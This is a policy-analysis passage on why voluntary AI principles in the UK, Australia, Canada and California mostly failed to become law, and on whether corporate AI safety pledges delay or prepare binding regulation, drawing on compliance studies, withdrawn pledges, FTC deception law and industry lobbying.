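Successive British governments have argued that the principles don't need an AI law because regulators can already apply them. They have a reasonable case. The medicines regulator has authority over AI that counts as a medical device, and discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program causes it. In October 2023 the data protection regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over its chatbot, My AI, because the company might not have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

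Parliament has also passed laws for particular uses of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This duty is more precise than anything in the white paper because it gives a standard of comparison.

Existing UK regulators can cover only the fields Parliament has given them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, pointed out in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles in full. In recruitment, for example, a rejected applicant can complain about discrimination or misuse of personal data, but no regulator oversees hiring as a whole. Development of the most powerful models is another gap. The AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies and has no power to stop a release.

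The defence is therefore stronger for the five principles than for Labour's promise on powerful models. A duty to have due regard to the principles would probably have changed little at regulators already using them, and it couldn't have helped where no regulator existed.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in November 2019, covering much the same themes as the OECD's. In September 2024 the Labor government turned them into a more practical voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails", including risk management, testing, human control, record-keeping, and a way for people to challenge a decision.

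On the same day, the government proposed making ten guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses. Nine were the same as in the voluntary standard. The tenth in the standard asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the mandatory version would require them to show that their systems complied. The government offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy.

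Australia's Labor Party won the May 2025 election, but Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal for mandatory AI guardrails, lost his post. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and warned that poorly designed rules could reduce that gain. Business groups had made similar arguments, while trade unions and Husic wanted legislation.

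The Australian government's National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the proposed mandatory guardrails. It relied on existing laws and included almost A$30 million for an AI safety institute. By then, shorter guidance had also replaced the voluntary guardrails, which were supposed to prepare companies for the mandatory ones.

One piece of the 2019 transparency principle did become law, through a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. Legislators could add this duty to an existing law with an existing regulator, and didn't have to agree on what counts as high-risk AI.

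### Canada's bill and its voluntary code

Canada got closest to a general law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition to later regulations, so legislators could not tell which companies it would bind. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed the main types of high-impact system.

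While Parliament considered the bill, the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. It has six principles: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. The government presented the code as a stopgap until the law took effect. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to sign, arguing that Canada needed more builders and not more referees, but dozens of organisations eventually did.

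Large technology companies thought the bill's definitions were too broad. Civil society groups complained that the government had consulted too few people before introducing it, that it didn't cover the government's own AI, and that the minister responsible for promoting the industry would also oversee its regulation. Some asked the government to withdraw the AI part of the bill and start again.

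On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended the bill but left in place the temporary code that was meant to precede the law. The committee studying the bill had spent months on its privacy provisions. Trudeau's party won the April election under Mark Carney and could have introduced the act again, but it didn't because the new government had other priorities. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would concentrate on the economic benefits.

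Canada's government had already set binding rules for its own use of AI. Since 2020, a Treasury Board directive has required federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, and to explain their decisions. The board could issue the directive without a vote in Parliament.

### A resolution without duties

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a conference at Asilomar, California. It produced 23 principles on research, ethics and the long-term future, each supported by at least 90% of participants. In the late summer of 2018 California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 as guiding values for AI development and public policy.

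A concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion. It doesn't go to the governor for signature and creates no legal duties. Some of the Asilomar principles would have been hard to turn into legal duties anyway. One says that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, which California can't prevent. Another says that any superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, which courts would struggle to identify.

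A few weeks later, California's governor signed a law against using undisclosed bots to deceive buyers or voters. Unlike the resolution, the bot law specified who had to do what. The same legislators had passed both that summer, so neither hostility to regulation nor a lack of interest in AI explains the difference.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent British principles came from a meeting that King Charles held in September 2026 with leaders of AI companies at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. The ten principles, as listed in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), can be summarised as follows:

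1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Developers of the most advanced AI should be cautious.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power over AI brings responsibility, and those who hold it should be accountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable for the gravest decisions.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
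8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI should improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

The text beneath these headings is more specific in places. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. The rule on killing is close to the limit on autonomous weapons that states had failed to agree to negotiate two weeks earlier. Thesis9 adds that people should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice.

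The companies involved in the Dumfries House Principles probably supported the text without signing it, though reports disagree. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Faisal writes that the document has no list of signatories, and KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites a report in which royal sources spoke of "voluntary support" and no firm had formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part, including Amazon, but doesn't call them signatories. Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also describes the companies only as participants.

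LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The foundation's statement that they are not meant to "prescribe a regulatory system" strongly suggests that they have no legal force, and no report mentions a penalty or anyone who will check compliance. The missing signatures also matter, because a regulator can act against a company for breaking a public promise only if it can show that the company made one.

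Some supporters don't see the lack of rules as a weakness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies couldn't keep acting as if the decisions were theirs alone. Legislators and companies have had only days to respond, so it is too early to judge the principles.

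### Comparing five possible causes

A cause can't explain failure by itself if it was also present in places that passed laws. The table therefore compares the older cases with the EU, South Korea, Japan and California. It omits the Dumfries House Principles because they are so new.

| Possible cause | Where principles stayed voluntary | Where a law passed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No bill to carry the principle | Australia; the Asilomar principles; the UK had only Holmes's bill | None, since a statute needs a bill |
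| Change of government | UK in 2024; a new prime minister in Canada | South Korea, during a presidential impeachment |
| Fear of losing investment | UK, Australia, Canada | EU, South Korea, Japan |
| Industry opposition | Australia, Canada | EU, California |
| Wording too vague to enforce | Asilomar principles; partly the UK's | EU, where standards were supposed to supply the detail |

Except in the Asilomar case, vague wording is the weakest of these explanations. Australia's guardrails were at least as specific as many duties in the EU's AI Act, and Congress passed the Sherman Act despite its vague wording.

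Changes of government have had no consistent effect. The UK government elected in 2024 promised more AI legislation than the previous one, and Australia dropped its plan under the party that had proposed it. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, twelve days after it impeached the president.

Industry opposition and fear of losing investment are more serious explanations, but in California and South Korea they mostly weakened the laws rather than stopping them.

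The effect of these pressures also depended on how far a law had got. Governments became more worried about competitiveness in 2025, when the Trump administration was discouraging AI regulation at home and abroad. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, so it had to pass another law even to postpone the high-risk duties. Australia had only a proposal, which ministers could drop without a vote. Canada's government didn't reintroduce its bill, and the UK government kept putting off a bill it had never published.

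Who can bring a bill to a vote explains more than the absence of a bill, which is partly just another way of saying that no law passed. In the UK, Australia and Canada, the government controls most of the time in the elected chamber, so a proposal usually fails when ministers lose interest. Holmes could get his bill through the Lords but no further. In California, Scott Wiener didn't need the governor's support to introduce SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047. South Korean legislators merged many separate bills into one act. Legislators who can act without the executive can keep pursuing a proposal, but they still need a majority to pass it. Brazil's Congress and the US Congress both have this independence, and neither has passed a general AI law.

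### Did poorly fitted transfers fail?

Prediction 6 is that borrowed rules fail where the institutions they need are missing. Canada's bill and Australia's guardrails both resembled the EU's approach in imposing stricter duties on riskier uses. Both countries had courts and regulators able to support such rules, though Canada's plan for oversight inside a ministry was weak. Both proposals failed before anyone had to follow them, so we can't tell whether the rules would have worked. This makes them a poor test of the prediction, because the theory behind it concerns policies that governments have put into practice.

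The EU is a better test because it borrowed the AI Act's structure from its own product-safety laws. The people who write standards for toys and machinery can draw on decades of engineering experience, but most of the AI standards were still missing when the high-risk duties were due to start. This was an incomplete transfer in Dolowitz and Marsh's terms. It supports prediction 6, but it is only one case, and the duties may still work once the standards exist.

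For the prediction to hold, borrowed laws must also do better in places they suit. New York took much of its RAISE Act from California, which has a similar legal system and regulates many of the same companies. Peru, by contrast, may lack the capacity to enforce its EU-style laws. If New York enforces its law from 2027 and Peru doesn't enforce its own, that would support the prediction much better than the Canadian and Australian proposals can.

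## Do voluntary pledges delay binding law or prepare it?

People who think voluntary pledges delay binding law and people who think they prepare it can both point to real cases. Canada's voluntary code on generative AI was meant to apply until a law took effect, but the bill failed and the code remained in place. In California, legislators cited companies' own safety frameworks as a reason to make such frameworks compulsory.

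### The case that pledges delay law

The delay argument has three premises. Legislators act mainly when voters, campaigners or officials demand it. A visible pledge persuades some of these people that the problem is under control. Companies know this, so they promise enough to reduce the demand but less than a law would require.

Critics of AI principles, such as Thomas Metzinger of the EU's expert group, call the use of voluntary pledges to delay binding law "ethics washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, also blames governments, arguing that those unable or unwilling to regulate can choose ethics as the easy option.

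Christoph Lütge, who headed an AI ethics centre in Munich that Facebook had funded with $7.5 million, told Times Higher Education that the outcome counts, whatever a company's motives. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right to focus on the outcome, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether its pledge delays a law or helps bring one about. Wagner's main example was the European Commission's plan for ethics guidelines, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after publishing them.

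The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the delay argument into a formal model, which they published in its final form in 2000. Their example is pollution, and the model has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law. If they do, the firms lobby against them.
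3. The firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Consumers stay out of politics if lobbying would cost them more than they would gain from a law. In simplified notation, they stay out if U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − K, where U is their well-being, V is the cut firms make voluntarily, M is the further cut a law would add, and K is the cost of organising and lobbying. Firms can therefore offer less than a law would require, as long as consumers' remaining gain from a law is no larger than K.

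Firms can pre-empt a law this way only if K, the cost to consumers of organising, is neither very high nor very low. If K is very high, consumers would not lobby anyway, so firms have no reason to promise anything. If K is very low, the promise needed to keep consumers from lobbying costs firms too much. Firms can pre-empt a law in more cases if they coordinate their promises.

In this model, consumers who accept the voluntary cut are, under certain conditions, better off than if they had fought for a law, because both sides avoid the cost of the fight. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot reverse the cut, for instance because they have built it into their equipment. This assumption is weaker for AI policies, which a company can rewrite much more easily than it can rebuild a factory.

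The model also predicts that firms will restrain themselves more when regulation seems more likely. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not then regulate fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues use membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and releases were lower in states where membership was higher. Using a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

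Experimental evidence supports the premise that voluntary action reduces demand for regulation. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured preferences about environmental regulation, so they don't show that AI pledges have stopped any law.

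### The case that pledges prepare law

On the other view, pledges prepare binding law. Legislators often hesitate because they don't know whether a rule would work or what it would cost. Pledges let companies try a practice first, and officials and outside experts learn from the results. Companies also find it harder to argue that a rule is impossible when some of them already do what it would require.

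The law professor Gary Marchant is a leading defender of the view that voluntary pledges prepare binding law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that soft law provides "experience and field testing" for later regulation and sometimes gradually "hardens" into it. His AI example, California's resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, is weak because the resolution created no duties. The state's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, is a much better example.

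Marchant also accepts one premise of the delay argument, that companies want to avoid formal regulation. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he writes that voluntary standards for self-driving cars could work for this reason. He had heard people insist 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law may have been the best option in the meantime, but the 15-year gap makes it harder to argue that it was preparing the way for binding law.

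Another difficulty is that most of the AI programmes he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez counted had no public enforcement mechanism, and legislators can't learn much from a programme if nobody reports its results.

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) argues that soft law, which includes voluntary pledges, can either delay binding law or prepare it. Earlier scholars had mostly treated soft law as an alternative to binding law or as a complement that leads to a treaty or fills in its details. Shaffer and Pollack add that governments use soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike. They expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree, particularly over who bears the costs. They wrote about states, but the same reasoning applies to companies that would have to pay to comply with a new law.

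### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. The company can make a pledge that costs 10 to keep.

| Situation | Cost of pledge | Chance of law | Cost of law | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Pledge reduces demand for the law | 10 | 30% | 100 | 40 |
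| Pledge proves the law is feasible | 10 | 60% | 100 | 70 |
| Pledge proves feasibility and makes the law milder | 10 | 60% | 40 | 34 |

If the pledge cuts the chance of a law to 30%, the company saves 10 on balance. If the pledge instead convinces legislators that the law is workable, and the chance rises to 60%, the company loses 20. With these numbers, a pledge saves the company money only if it cuts the chance of a law below 40%.

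The choice between delay and preparation leaves out the case in the last row, where a pledge can make a law more likely but also cheaper to comply with, because legislators copy what the company already does. The company then gains 16 compared with making no pledge, even though it probably ends up regulated.

The best evidence on whether pledges delay binding law or prepare it would come from comparing similar places that faced the same problem, only some of which had pledges. Legislators' reasons for supporting or dropping a bill are also useful, as is whether companies support bills that would make their own promises binding, and whether they keep those promises once the threat of a law has passed. Counting the pledges that came before laws would not answer the question. Companies make more promises when they expect regulation, so pledges and laws would often appear together even if each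 pledge made a law somewhat less likely.

### Do companies keep their pledges?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

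The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Companies that make no audio or images raised that average because they got full marks automatically, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting trained models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would be only 21%.

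A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A company could also score well without the pledge having changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so it is hard to know what the companies would have done without them.

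The safety frameworks promised at the 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, eight had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. The deadline for publishing the promised frameworks was that February, so it probably had some effect.

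A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

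These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The study also contains good evidence that pledges prepare binding law. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Legislators could require all of those practices, each of which at least one company has already promised.

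### Pledges that companies withdrew

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments that share their values, including on national security. Google still promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but that leaves much more room for military work than a list of exclusions.

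Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, that no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone, and that governments had been slow to act. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular risk reports.

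Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally well in 2023. A promise to pause alone matters most when other companies don't pause, which is when Anthropic now considers it unwise. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against their competitors, the whole industry could gradually lower its standards.

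These withdrawals undermine one part of the self-regulation model, the assumption that the public can safely accept a voluntary measure because firms can't reverse it. They are weaker evidence that the companies made the promises to avoid regulation. Washington was never close to banning military AI, so the prospect of defence contracts explains Google's decision better than a reduced threat of regulation does.

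Anthropic's case partly supports the argument that voluntary pledges prepare binding law. The company had hoped that policies like its own would inform legislation, and three states did make safety frameworks compulsory. But none of those states had required companies to pause by the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so. SB 53 already required the company to publish and explain such changes to its policy, but did not prevent them.

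### When is a broken promise deceptive?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break the law if the promise misled people. Under a 1983 policy statement by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A promise therefore has to be specific. "Outside experts test every model before release" is a factual claim that a regulator can check, while "we take safety seriously" is too vague to mislead a reasonable person. Materiality could be a bigger obstacle, since few people choose a chatbot based on how well its developer protects the model from theft, though a business customer might.

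A company that announces it is withdrawing a pledge before changing its behaviour has probably not deceived later customers. Its position is weaker if it applies the change to people who relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and changed its privacy policy afterwards.

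The penalties are often small at first. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. It accepted 20 years of privacy monitoring but paid no fine. The FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company before it can seek large penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and investors can sue over false statements that affected a company's share price. In 2002 California's highest court allowed a private claim against Nike over its statements about working conditions in suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

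SB 53 makes enforcement simpler in principle, because the state only has to show that a large developer departed from its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A vaguely written framework can thus protect a company even when the law requires the company to follow it.

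### What companies lobbied for

A company can be expected to support bills that would turn its pledges into law if it wants binding rules, and to oppose them if it doesn't. The record is mixed and varies by company.

OpenAI publicly called for regulation in 2023. That June, Time magazine reported that the company had privately asked EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in the AI Act. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, though the amount doesn't show what it asked for.

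Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which included a duty of reasonable care. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, but OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2025, while the legislature was considering it, to suggest an alternative way to comply. California would treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was offering voluntary agreements as a substitute for a binding rule, which is close to what Shaffer and Pollack describe. The final law doesn't exempt companies that sign such agreements.

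Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have made publishing safety reports, which began as a voluntary promise, part of a legal defence.

Some of the money went into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

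This pattern fits the last row of the illustrative calculation better than either simple theory. Companies were most willing to accept laws that required what they already did, and they resisted new liability. Pledges seem to have prepared the way for rules on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. There is some evidence that companies used pledges to argue against legislation imposing stricter duties, but we can't tell whether the pledges changed any votes, and SB 1047 might have failed even without them.

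### How long preparation took for privacy

The OECD adopted voluntary privacy guidelines in September 1980, almost 39 years before its AI principles. Under the guidelines' eight principles, organisations should, for example, limit the personal data they collect, state what they will use it for, keep it secure and let people see and correct it.

The EU adopted its first general data protection law, the Data Protection Directive, in October 1995, 15 years after the 1980 guidelines. Member states had until October 1998 to put it into national law. The GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, took effect in May 2018, nearly 38 years after the guidelines. By then, data protection law was also useful against problems that few people had in mind in 1980. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) names it as one of the two most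 relevant legal tools against discrimination by AI.

These laws also had other sources, some older than the guidelines. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, Sweden followed in 1973, and West Germany and France had national laws by the end of the decade. The OECD wrote its guidelines partly because governments feared that conflicting national laws would obstruct the flow of data between countries. The Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty for signature in January 1981, four months after the OECD adopted the guidelines. According to its preamble, the 1995 directive builds on that treaty.

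The OECD guidelines' accountability principle took especially long to appear in EU law under its own name. It made organisations accountable for following the other principles. The 1995 directive gave them a similar responsibility but did not call it accountability. The GDPR uses the term and also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

The United States also endorsed the same guidelines. In the early 1980s the US government encouraged companies to adopt them, and more than a hundred companies and trade associations said they would. Congress passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as video rentals and children's websites, but by the end of 2025 it still had not passed a general privacy law for private companies. The FTC filled part of the gap by treating broken privacy promises as deception, but companies generally don't have to make such promises.

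The same voluntary text was therefore followed by a general law in Europe but not in the United States. Europe already had differing national laws, which gave businesses trading across its internal borders a reason to want a single set of rules. That probably mattered more than the guidelines did. American states have also passed their own privacy laws since 2018, but disagreement over whether a federal law should override them has helped block a general privacy law in Congress, and the same kind of disagreement has helped block a federal AI law.
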